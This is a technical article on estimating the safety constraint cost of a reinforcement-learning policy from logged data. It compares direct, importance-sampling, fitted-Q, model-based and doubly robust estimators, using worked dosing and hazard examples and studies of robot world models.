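# Doubly robust and model-based off-policy estimators of constraint cost

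## Estimating a safety cost from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a decision rule would perform using only data from a different one. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with systems choosing actions one after another, where a decision rule is called a policy. Hospitals, advertisers and robot makers keep logs of what their current policy did and what followed, and they would like to use those logs to judge a new policy before anyone runs it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that testing a new policy directly may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal.

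Those reasons matter more when the analyst is estimating a safety cost, such as collisions per trip or the share of patients who come to harm. Measuring such a cost by trial means causing the harm that a limit on it is meant to prevent. Without a trial, the analyst can fit a model of the cost and use its prediction for the new policy, or reweight the logged outcomes to resemble what the new policy would have produced. Doubly robust estimators do both, by adding a reweighted correction to the model's prediction.

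### The constrained problem and the log

The usual setting is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step t the system is in a state s_t, and a policy π picks an action a_t with probability π(a_t | s_t). The environment then produces a reward r_t and a cost c_t and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constraint cost of π is the expected total cost over an episode of H steps:

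J_c(π) = E_π[ c_1 + γ c_2 + γ² c_3 + … + γ^(H−1) c_H ]

E_π is the average over episodes that π generates, and the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, gives later costs less weight. The policy meets the constraint when J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is a limit fixed in advance. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly this notation to define the learning problem as finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

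The cost can be any additive quantity. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) gives the example of a cost that is 1 on reaching an error state and 0 otherwise, which turns the constraint into a cap on the probability of error. A limit on expected cost is a fairly modest safety requirement, since a policy can satisfy it even if a few episodes go very badly. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also describes a stricter constraint, which each state either satisfies or violates.

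A behaviour policy b produced the data, a log of n episodes that each consist of a sequence of states, actions and costs. The analyst wants to estimate the cost of a target policy π. The behaviour policy may have been unsafe, and Le and colleagues allow for logs from policies that broke the constraints. Such logs can even help, because harmful episodes provide information about harm.

In supervised learning, one can check a constraint on a classifier by running it on the data and counting. A log of decisions does not allow this, because it records only what happened after the actions b took, not what would have happened after other actions. As Le and colleagues observe, certifying that a policy satisfies a constraint is therefore itself an off-policy evaluation problem.

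### The direct method

The direct method replaces the missing outcomes with predictions. Let q̂(s, a) be an estimate of the cost-to-go, the expected remaining cost after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Averaging over the actions that π might take gives the predicted cost from a state, and averaging that over the logged starting states gives the estimate:

v̂(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) q̂(s, a)

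Ĵ_DM = (1/n) Σ_i v̂(s_1 of episode i)

q̂ is just a regression of cost on the state and action when each episode has only one decision, but with many decisions the analyst has to learn either the cost-to-go or a simulator of the environment.

An estimator is judged by its bias and its variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the estimates over many hypothetical logs of the same size. Variance measures how much the estimate would change from one log to the next, and its square root is the standard error. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derive both for the one-decision case, treating the fitted model as given. The bias of the direct method is the model's average error on the actions that the target policy chooses. The method's variance is 1/n times the variance of the predictions across contexts. It has no term for the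 randomness of outcomes or for the behaviour policy, so the estimate is as steady for a target policy that differs greatly from the behaviour policy as for one that hardly differs.

Jiang and Li argue that the bias generally cannot be measured, which limits the value of this low variance. In large problems, the model must generalise to states and actions that never appear in the log. The true cost function may also lie outside the class of functions being fitted, and there is generally no way to tell from the data how far outside it is.

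### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses no cost model. It is an old statistical device for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. In a decision process the relevant samples are episodes. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, which leaves only the policies. The importance ratio at step t is

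ρ_t = π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t)

and the cumulative ratio ρ_1:t is the product ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_t. If π would have taken the logged action twice as often as b at each of two steps, the cost at the second step counts four times.

The crudest estimator multiplies an episode's whole cost by the ratio for the whole episode. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, noticed that this brings in irrelevant factors: the weight on an outcome at step t should not depend on actions that come later. Their per-decision estimator, here with costs in place of rewards, stops the product at the step in question:

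Ĵ_IS = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ_1:t c_t

where the ratios and costs are those of episode i. They proved it unbiased, provided that b gives every action some probability in every state. The analyst also has to know b's probabilities or estimate them well. This is easy when b is a piece of software with recorded settings and much harder when b is a roomful of doctors.

Importance sampling can have high variance. For a target policy that always takes one particular action in each context, the variance formula of Dudík and colleagues contains a term proportional to (1 − p)/p, where p is the behaviour policy's probability of that action. This factor is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.1, and 99 at p = 0.01. Over many steps the importance ratios multiply, and Jiang and Li warn that the variance easily grows exponentially with episode length, even for the per-step version of the estimator.

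In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) computed the whole-episode version of the estimator on 100,000 episodes of a simplified mountain-car task, a standard test problem. Each episode had 20 steps, and returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191, but the largest was about 316, and their bound allowed values up to around 2.5 billion. An average over such values can look stable until one rare episode changes it, and for a safety cost that episode may well be the one with the accident.

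### Coverage

Both methods depend on coverage, the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that the target policy would reach. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain that a typical guarantee bounds the estimation error in terms of the sample size, the complexity of the model class and a coverage parameter. The simplest such parameter is the largest value, over all states and actions, of the target policy's visiting frequency divided by the frequency in the data. A milder form of coverage is enough if the cost-to-go is linear in some known features and the feature class meets a further technical condition. The data then need only span the target policy's average feature vector and may miss many individual states, but the analyst has to assume that the linear form is correct.

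Poor coverage damages the direct method because the fitted model is most accurate where the data are. Dudík and colleagues point out that the model is fitted without knowledge of π and may fit best in regions that π never visits. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of advertising systems, identifies the same weakness as the method's key limitation, because the model learns from impressions under the logging policy and then has to predict impressions under a candidate policy.

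When coverage is low, importance sampling puts very large weights on a few records. The estimator is unbiased only if b gives some probability to every action that π might take. If b never takes one of those actions, the log has no record of it to reweight, so the action contributes nothing to the sum. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that the estimate is then too low. A low estimate is cautious for rewards, which they were estimating, but dangerous when someone applies the same code to a cost.

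More data of the same kind does not fill such a gap, and large-sample theory is of little help when samples are finite. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) stresses that in that setting the choice of logging policy strongly affects both bias and variance. Someone has usually chosen the logging policy for other reasons before a safety evaluation begins.

### Why the direction of an error matters

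Much of the literature scores estimators by mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance, which treats an estimate 0.02 too high and one 0.02 too low as equally bad. For a safety constraint, underestimating the cost is more dangerous because it can lead to false acceptance, in which a policy that violates the limit goes into use. An overestimate can block a policy that meets the limit. This is a loss, particularly if the policy it would have replaced is worse, but it creates no new danger for the people exposed to the system.

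Constraints also require more accurate estimates than rewards do. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, explain that a learner can tolerate errors in estimated reward as long as the better actions still rank higher. A constraint, however, compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit d. If every candidate policy's cost estimate is too low by 0.02, their ranking doesn't change, but every policy with a true cost between d and d + 0.02 wrongly passes. Lee and colleagues found in their experiments that constraining the plain cost estimate could lead to violations in the real environment, and they constrained an upper bound on the cost instead.

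An algorithm that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost favours actions whose estimates happen to be too low, so the minimum of several noisy estimates is on average below the true minimum. Gao and colleagues looked for this effect in two established constrained-learning algorithms by comparing the learned cost values with averages over 1,000 fresh episodes. They found consistent and significant underestimates across environments during training. Those algorithms could still gather new data, whereas a learner that works only from a log cannot correct an underestimate by taking the action and observing its cost. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes both unsafe and overly conservative policies to biased value estimates from incomplete coverage.

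The selection effect applies to whole policies too. An analyst who searches a log for a policy with a low estimated cost and then evaluates it on the same log will tend to underestimate its cost. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues guard against this by searching on one fifth of the data and keeping the rest for a single test. The user sets a tolerated probability δ of returning a policy below the required performance, and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" when no policy passes. The matching rule for a cost limit accepts π only if an upper confidence bound on J_c(π) is at or below d. This rule depends on a valid bound, and a bound built from the standard error alone leaves out the estimator's bias.

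### The dosing example

An example with one decision per patient shows how bad the results of that omission can be. A clinic gives each patient either a low or a high dose of a drug. The cost is 1 if the patient comes to harm and 0 otherwise, so the constraint cost is the harm rate, and the limit is d = 0.10. The clinic has 1,000 records from its current policy and is considering a new policy that gives the high dose much more often.

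| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Behaviour policy's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Target policy's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Importance ratio | 0.56 | 5 |

The true cost of the target policy is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11, a violation, though not by much.

Suppose the clinic uses the direct method with a cost model that ignores the dose. The model predicts the overall harm rate in the log for everyone, which is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038 on average. This is an excellent estimate of the behaviour policy's harm rate, but not of the target policy's. With 1,000 records, the standard error is about 0.006, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.026 to 0.050. The limit is ten standard errors above the estimate, so the target policy appears almost certainly safe. A hundred times as many records would reduce the standard error to 0.0006 but leave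 the estimate at about 0.038.

The importance sampling estimate is correct on average, since 0.1 × 5 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.02 = 0.11. Its standard error is about 0.022, almost all of it from the 20 or so patients in the log who received the high dose and came to harm. Each of them adds 0.005 to the estimate, and their number varies by four or five from one log to another. Roughly one log in three would give an estimate below the limit of 0.10, so a clinic that relied on the point estimate would often wrongly accept the policy. But a typical 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.15, so a clinic that required the upper bound to be below the limit would reject it. Reducing the standard error to 0.005, half the distance between the true cost and the limit, would take nearly 20,000 records.

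Importance sampling loses this advantage if the clinic has never given the high dose. Every record is then for a low dose and has a weight of 0.5, so the estimate centres on 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.002. This is further from the truth than the careless model's estimate. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is 0.5 but would be about 1 with adequate coverage.

With the original log, a model that fitted a separate harm rate to each dose would also have avoided the mistake. Its estimates would centre on 0.11, but with a standard error of about 0.020, hardly smaller than that of importance sampling. Most of the dose-blind model's precision came from using data on 900 low-dose patients to estimate the harm rate at a dose they never received.

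## Predicting the cost with a learned value function or learned dynamics

In the dosing example, the cost model was a table with one harm rate per dose, because each patient's record ended after a single decision. When decisions follow one another, an action can be harmless in itself but lead to a state where harm is likely, so the model has to account for costs that occur many steps later. Fitted Q evaluation does this by regressing the cost-to-go on logged states and actions, without modeling the environment. The alternative is to learn how the environment moves from state to state, simulate the target policy in that model and add up the costs.

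Both are forms of the direct method, so nothing in either procedure corrects the prediction when the model is wrong.

### Fitted Q evaluation

The cost-to-go obeys a recursion. The expected remaining cost from a state and action is the cost of the present step plus the discounted cost-to-go from wherever that step leads:

q(s, a) = E[ c + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the average is over the environment's randomness. Each logged record supplies s, a, c and s′, and the analyst knows π, so the only unknown on the right is q itself. Le and colleagues proposed fitted Q evaluation as a way round this circularity. It puts the latest estimate in place of q and improves that estimate by repeated regression:

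1. Start with any guess q̂_0, such as zero everywhere.
2. For every logged record, compute the target y = c + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) q̂_(k−1)(s′, a′).
3. Fit q̂_k by least-squares regression of y on (s, a), using any function class, such as a neural network.
4. After K passes, average the predictions over the starting states and π's actions, as in the direct method's formula.

If the first guess is zero, q̂_1 estimates the cost of the present step, q̂_2 the cost over two steps, and so on. A danger 20 steps ahead therefore takes about 20 passes to affect the estimate at the starting state. The next states all come from the log, but the actions a′ come from π, and the behaviour policy may rarely have taken them in those states. In that case the regression extrapolates their values, and the next pass uses those values as if they were data.

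The error bound that Le and colleagues prove has a term for each thing that can go wrong. With high probability,

|Ĵ_FQE − J_c(π)| ≤ √γ / (1 − γ)^(3/2) × [ √β (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) C / √(1 − γ) ]

The last term, in which C is the largest possible cost per step, comes from stopping after K passes and quickly becomes negligible as K grows. The coefficient β, which is at least 1, is a demanding measure of coverage: it measures how far the states and actions that policies can reach depart from those in the log. More data reduce ε but not d, which measures misspecification as the function class's worst error in representing the right-hand side of the recursion.

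The factor in front is about 87 at γ = 0.95 and nearly 1,000 at γ = 0.99. Even with perfect coverage and unlimited passes, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 at γ = 0.95 would require 2d + ε to be under 0.0006. The formula is therefore too loose to certify a cost limit of 0.10, but it is useful for showing which errors more data can fix.

### Checking constraints on a frozen lake and a racetrack

Le and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation inside an algorithm that learns a policy from a log. The algorithm proposes a policy, estimates its constraint cost, and raises the penalty on that cost whenever the estimate is above the limit. If the estimate is too low, the penalty is too low as well. Their guarantee for the whole algorithm assumes d is zero but still allows the true cost to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks with more data and a larger cap on the penalty.

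The first test was FrozenLake, a navigation task on an 8-by-8 grid with holes. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole, and a fall costs 1. The log contained 5,000 episodes from a deliberately poor behaviour policy, which chose its action at random 95% of the time, according to the paper's appendix. Le and colleagues set the limit at 0.10, about three quarters of the behaviour policy's own cost, so the algorithm had to produce a safer policy than the behaviour policy. When they ran the learned policies in the real environment, the policies always satisfied the constraint, and the final one was better than the behaviour policy at reaching the goal and avoiding holes.

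The second test was a car-racing game in which the state is a 96-by-96 colour image and the agent has 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. The log held about 1,500 episodes and 94,000 transitions from randomised versions of a trained driver. Two constraints, both of which conflict with driving fast, limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane to about 75% of an unconstrained driver's levels. The early policies broke the braking limit, but the final one met both limits and drove about as well as the unconstrained driver. Finding such a policy by hand would have been tedious, because only about 10% of the policies that a standard learner produced in a grid search over fixed penalties met both limits.

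Le and colleagues also compared fitted Q evaluation with per-decision importance sampling and two doubly robust estimators. For each task they picked one policy and estimated its constraint cost from random subsets of the log, from 10% to 100% of the transitions, with 30 trials each. On FrozenLake, fitted Q evaluation was about as good as the doubly robust estimators, and its estimates approached the true value as the subset grew. On the racing task it was much more accurate than all the other estimators. This fits the theory, since importance ratios multiply along an episode and the longest episode in the racing log had 469 steps.

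Both tests suited a regression method, though, because the data contained many costs to learn from. A behaviour policy with a cost of about 0.13 must have led to more than 600 falls into a hole in 5,000 episodes, and the racing costs accrue throughout an episode. These results don't justify expecting the same accuracy for an accident that appears in the log only twice.

### Learning the dynamics and simulating the policy

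The other route starts with a model of the transitions, whose form depends on the state. With only a few states, the analyst can estimate the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a by counting how often that move appears in the log and dividing by the number of times a was taken in s. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a table of these estimates for small gridworlds. For a simulated running robot, whose state is a list of 17 numbers, they trained several neural networks that each output the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over the next state. For a racing game with images as input, they used a network that compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code.

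A single Gaussian has one peak, which is awkward when a car either grips the road or skids. Autoregressive models are more flexible. They predict the next state one number at a time, each conditional on the numbers already drawn:

p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′_1 | s, a) × p(s′_2 | s′_1, s, a) × p(s′_3 | s′_1, s′_2, s, a) × …

An autoregressive density network can represent how a skid changes speed and heading together. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) compares these networks with the more common ensembles of Gaussian networks.

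With any dynamics model, the analyst simulates an episode by taking a starting state from the log, then repeatedly drawing an action from π and the next state from the model, recording the cost at each step until the episode ends. The estimate is the average total cost over many rollouts. One simulator can serve for many policies and many costs, whereas fitted Q evaluation needs a new regression for each policy and each cost. The simulator also produces whole episodes, so an engineer can see how a predicted accident came about.

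Running more rollouts reduces the random error in a simulated cost but doesn't correct errors in the model. A narrow interval around the simulated cost therefore shows only that many rollouts were run, not that the model is accurate.

Model errors also build up within a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) bounds how fast this happens. If the learned and true distributions of the next state overlap by at least 99% everywhere, then the distributions over states after t steps overlap by at least 0.99^t, which is 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100.

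Earlier analyses added up the errors and so overcounted the misplaced probability. For γ = 0.99 and a cost between 0 and 1 per step, the largest possible total cost is 100. The older bound on the error is 99, almost the maximum, while Lobel and Parr's is about 50. They also use a two-state example to show that no better bound of this kind exists. In one version the process stays in its starting state forever, and in the other it has a small chance at each step of moving to the second state and staying there. A simulator that leaves out a rare accident makes the same kind of error as mistaking the second version for the first.

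### The cost simulation lemma

A bound that assumes the same model error in every state is pessimistic, because the model may be inaccurate in states that π never visits. The cost simulation lemma instead weights the transition error in each state by how often π visits that state.

Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true transition probabilities and T̂(s′ | s, a) the learned ones. Let Ĵ_c(π) be the cost of π in the simulator, averaged over enough rollouts to eliminate sampling noise. To keep the algebra short, we leave out discounting and assume that each step's cost is a known function of only the state in which the step ends. Let g_t(s′) be the true expected cost from the end of step t onwards when that step ends in s′, including the cost of arriving there.

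Now imagine an episode that takes its first j transitions from the simulator and the rest from the real environment, and let W_j be its expected cost. W_0 is then the true cost J_c(π), and W_H is the simulated cost Ĵ_c(π). The gap between them is a sum of single switches:

J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π) = (W_0 − W_1) + (W_1 − W_2) + … + (W_(H−1) − W_H)

The episodes behind W_(t−1) and W_t have the same simulated past before transition t and follow the same real dynamics after it. Only transition t differs, being real for W_(t−1) and simulated for W_t. Hence

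W_(t−1) − W_t = Ê_π[ Σ_s′ ( T(s′ | s_t, a_t) − T̂(s′ | s_t, a_t) ) g_t(s′) ]

where Ê_π averages over the states and actions that π reaches at step t in the simulator. If the remaining cost can never exceed B, this difference is at most B times the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event. Adding up the steps gives the lemma:

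J_c(π) ≤ Ĵ_c(π) + B Σ_t Ê_π[ TV( T(· | s_t, a_t), T̂(· | s_t, a_t) ) ]

*MOPO* (2020), a paper on learning policies from logs, uses this switching argument for rewards, and Ma and colleagues extended the result to costs. Their version has discounting and no fixed end, so the sum becomes γ/(1 − γ) times an average over simulated visits. It also allows other measures of distance. Their printed proof drops a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in an intermediate line, but the final bound is correct. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) restates the lemma in work on taking patients off devices that support circulation.

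The analyst can run the simulator and list every state that π visits there, so averaging over simulated states is easy. But the quantity being averaged is the distance between T̂ and the unknown T. The analyst can use the log to estimate that distance only where it has records, and the simulated policy may go elsewhere. The exact gap also depends on g_t, the true cost-to-go, which the analyst is trying to estimate. Replacing g_t with its largest possible value, B, can make the bound very loose. If the analyst must also learn the cost rule, its errors add another term. Methods that add an uncertainty penalty to the simulated cost substitute an estimate for the unknown distance, and their guarantees depend on that estimate being large enough.

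The lemma has a mirror image that switches from the real environment to the simulator. *MoMA* (2024) states this form. The cost-to-go then belongs to the simulator and is therefore computable, but the average is over the states π visits in reality, which the analyst doesn't know. Both forms still require knowing how the true transitions behave along the target policy's path, and a log from a different policy may contain little information about that.

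### The hazard example

A small example shows how a model of the right form can still miss a danger. An episode has 20 steps. At each step the target policy takes an action that leads to an accident with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. An accident costs 1 and ends the episode. The true constraint cost is the probability of at least one accident,

J_c(π) = 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

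and the limit is 0.10, so the policy violates it by a wide margin. The log contains 60 visits to the relevant state and action, and the analyst fits the obvious model, which estimates the accident probability as the number of accidents divided by 60. The true environment belongs to this model class, and the estimated accident probability is unbiased.

| Accidents in 60 visits | Probability of such a log | Estimated accident probability | Predicted cost |
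|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.017 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.49 |
| 3 or more | 0.02 | 0.05 or more | 0.64 or more |

With probability 0.99^60, or about 0.55, the log contains no accident. The model then predicts a cost of zero, and the analyst accepts the policy. If the log contains one accident, the prediction is 0.29 and the analyst rejects the policy. Averaged over all possible logs, the prediction is about 0.16, which is close to the truth, but no single log gives a prediction near 0.16. The estimator therefore has a fairly small bias, yet it leads to false acceptance more than half the time.

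Switching to fitted Q evaluation does not help if no record in the log has a cost, because every target in the first regression is zero, and so is every target after that. Running a million rollouts does not help either, because a simulator with an accident probability of zero never produces an accident.

The lemma describes the failure accurately. When the model is learned from a log without accidents, its transitions differ from the true ones by a total variation of 0.01 at each of 20 steps. With B equal to 1, the bound on the true cost is 0 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.20, which is close to the actual cost of 0.18 and well above the limit. But the analyst would need the 0.01 to compute this bound, and cannot get it from the log.

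More data help here, though slowly, whereas they don't help with the clinic's dose-blind model. With 300 visits, the chance of a log without accidents falls to 5%. A predicted cost of 0.10 corresponds to an accident probability of about 0.005 per step, so a log with one accident in 300 visits still leads to acceptance. The total probability of false acceptance is therefore about 20%.

Ma and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence in 100 random gridworlds. Their learner re-estimated a count-based model after every 500 new samples and chose the best policy that met the cost limit according to the model. Without a margin for uncertainty, the learner eventually found the optimal policy, but along the way it chose more policies that broke the true limit than any version with a margin did. It recovered because it kept collecting data from its own policies, which an analyst with a fixed log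 cannot do.

### Robot safety inside learned world models

Since 2025 the most ambitious learned simulators have been video world models, which generate the images a robot's cameras would show after a given sequence of movements. The target policy uses these images to choose its next movements, and the model then generates new images.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to simulate a two-armed robot with four cameras. The team ran eight versions of its robot policy in the simulator on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged success in each eight-second video. It then compared the predictions with real trials. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose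 and fell with the real ones but were too low.

The team also tested one policy in four kinds of unfamiliar scene: a new background, small distracting objects, large distracting objects, and a new object to handle. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

The team edited hazards into the starting images to look for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The team rebuilt these scenes with physical props and observed the same behaviour. This is good evidence that a video model can be used to find real dangers, but it is not an estimate of constraint cost, because the team chose scenes for their hazards and did not estimate how often harm would occur in ordinary use. The simulator also had trouble with contact between the gripper and small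 objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

The usual measures in this field are also poorly suited to checking a cost limit. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the correlation between predicted and real success rates, and a penalty for pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. A simulator that predicted half of every policy's real accident rate would score perfectly on both measures, yet it would pass policies with nearly twice the permitted rate. The survey's view that these models can serve as high-fidelity verification tools before deployment is therefore too generous for safety limits. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that an evaluator should preserve the ranking, predicted success and risk profile of real policies, but its main measure is still agreement on success rates.

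The Veo-based simulator predicted too few successes, but other world models predict too many. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) took robot movements that complete a task and altered them so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object early. They then tested whether 12 world-model configurations showed the failure. The best did so in 87% of cases and the worst in only 13%, so the worst showed a success nearly nine times out of ten when the robot should have failed. Automated judges did the scoring and agreed with human experts in more than 85% of cases, so some scores may be wrong, but too few to explain results like these.

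Yang and colleagues blame the training data, in which successful demonstrations dominate and failures are scarce or missing. One of their comparisons supports this. Further training on demonstrations from a particular robot raised one model's task-completion score from 14 to 92, but the share of failures it showed correctly fell from 49% to 23%. A larger version of the original model showed even fewer failures correctly, at 13%. The hazard example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a model trained on data without accidents predicts that things will go well.

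*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran policies in seven world models and compared the results with those from a conventional physics simulator, which it treated as the truth. Across 20 two-armed tasks with five policies each, the best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the true ones, and the other six models' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Two runs of the physics simulator had a correlation of 0.94, so chance does not explain the world models' lower correlations. These results do not contradict Google DeepMind's, because the seven models did not include the Veo-based simulator and the tasks were different. But they show that the Veo-based simulator's accuracy does not extend to world models in general.

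Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. They selected 60 pairs of similar scenes between which the true success rate changed sharply, and the world models underestimated the change in 95% of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Two of the models predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, and the other five predicted no change or an improvement. The selected pairs are therefore atypical, but a safety evaluation needs to be accurate on scenes like these.

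Ordinary rollouts may also miss a danger that a world model can predict, because each video takes a lot of compute and the analyst generates only a few. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such events directly. Many video models turn random noise into a video, and once the robot's actions are fixed, the noise determines the outcome. The method adjusts this noise until the video shows a specified event, such as a spill or a collision, while keeping the noise statistically similar to an ordinary random draw. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, this raised the share of dangerous outcomes detected from 54% to 94%.

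Such a search can show that an accident is possible under the model, but it does not give the accident's probability, and a cost limit of 0.10 applies to that probability. The search also cannot be relied on to find an event that the model has never learned to produce. In the hazard example, a count-based model fitted to a log without accidents never produces one, so no search of the model can find one.

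How well a past comparison with reality predicts a simulator's accuracy also depends on the policy being tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The risk is greatest when developers also train the policy inside the simulator, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that one learned model can host both the training and the audit. Training then favors policies whose cost the model underestimates, just as a policy search on a log does. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable, and an audit in the same simulator will repeat that prediction.

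## Correcting the model with importance weights

An analyst can check a cost model for errors by comparing each logged cost with the model's prediction for the same state and action. Because the behaviour policy chose the logged actions, a plain average of the errors reflects that policy's mix of actions rather than the target policy's. The doubly robust estimator (DR) uses importance weights to correct the mix, then adds the weighted average error to the model's prediction for the target policy.

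### One decision

Dudík and colleagues brought this estimator to policy evaluation, adapting a form that statisticians had proposed for regression in 1976. For a log of n one-decision records it is

Ĵ_DR = (1/n) Σ_i [ v̂(s_i) + ρ_i ( c_i − q̂(s_i, a_i) ) ]

The first term alone is the direct method. If q̂ is zero everywhere, only importance sampling remains.

In the dosing example, the dose-blind model predicts a harm rate of 0.038 for everyone. This is 0.162 too low for the high dose and 0.018 too high for the low dose. Nine tenths of the logged patients had the low dose, so in the log the two errors cancel exactly, and the model looks accurate on the clinic's own data. The target policy gives each dose half the time, and with that mix the errors no longer cancel:

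0.038 + 0.5 × 0.162 − 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.110

DR therefore recovers the true cost on average from a model that misses it by a factor of nearly three.

The general proof needs one fact about importance ratios. Let f be any fixed function of the state and action. Averaging over the behaviour policy's actions in a state s gives

E_b[ ρ f(s, a) ] = Σ_a b(a | s) × ( π(a | s) / b(a | s) ) × f(s, a) = Σ_a π(a | s) f(s, a)

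With f = q̂, the right-hand side is v̂(s), so the terms v̂ and −ρ q̂ in the estimator cancel on average, whatever the model predicts. This leaves the average of ρ c, which is the true cost. The argument requires the same known probabilities and coverage as importance sampling, and also that q̂ does not depend on the records in the sum.

Under these conditions a wrong model increases variance but adds no bias. Suppose the clinic used a badly wrong model in which the high dose always causes harm and the low dose never does. The DR estimate would still average 0.11, but with 1,000 records its standard error would be 0.043, about twice that of plain importance sampling. A clinic that relied on the point estimate to check the cost limit would wrongly accept the policy in about two logs out of five, compared with one in three under importance sampling.

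The coverage condition is as strict as before. If the clinic had never given the high dose, a model fitted to its log without regard to dose would predict 0.02 for everyone. The model's errors on the low-dose records would average zero, and there would be no high-dose records to correct its prediction for that dose, so DR would return 0.02.

Dudík and colleagues tested the one-decision estimator on nine public classification datasets. The target policy was a classifier, the action was the label it chose, and a wrong label cost 1, so the quantity to estimate was the classifier's error rate. The log recorded the outcome for one label per example, drawn uniformly at random, so the ratios were known exactly. With a linear cost model, the direct method was off by 0.06 to 0.28, entirely because of bias. Importance sampling and DR never had a bias above 0.007. DR had a lower root mean squared error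 than importance sampling on seven datasets, tied on one and was very slightly worse on another. The largest reduction was 39%, on a letter-recognition task. In a second test, on visits to a web portal, the average reduction was only 13.6%.

### When the ratios may be wrong too

The name "doubly robust" refers to cases where the analyst must also estimate the behaviour policy. Suppose the clinic did not record how its doctors chose doses, and the analyst relies on a written protocol that calls for the high dose in one patient out of five, but the doctors gave it to one in ten. The analyst's ratios are then 2.5 for the high dose and 0.625 for the low dose, instead of 5 and 0.56. The table gives the average DR estimate in each case. The true cost is 0.110 and the limit is 0.10.

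| | Logging probability right (0.1) | Logging probability wrong (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model right | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Cost model ignores the dose | 0.110 | 0.068 |

If the cost model is right, its errors average zero for each dose, so they still average zero under any choice of weights. If the ratios are right, the earlier proof applies. If both are wrong, the estimate is 0.068, and the clinic would probably accept a policy that violates the limit.

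Dudík and colleagues derived the bias for this general case. Writing b̂ for the estimated behaviour policy and letting the target policy randomise, as it does in the clinic, the bias is

E_s Σ_a π(a | s) × [ q̂(s, a) − q(s, a) ] × [ 1 − b(a | s) / b̂(a | s) ]

Each term is the product of the model's error and the relative error in the logging probability, so it is zero if either error is zero and small if both are small. *CaMeWM* (2026), a paper on planning tumour treatment with a learned world model, proves the same product form for its own estimator.

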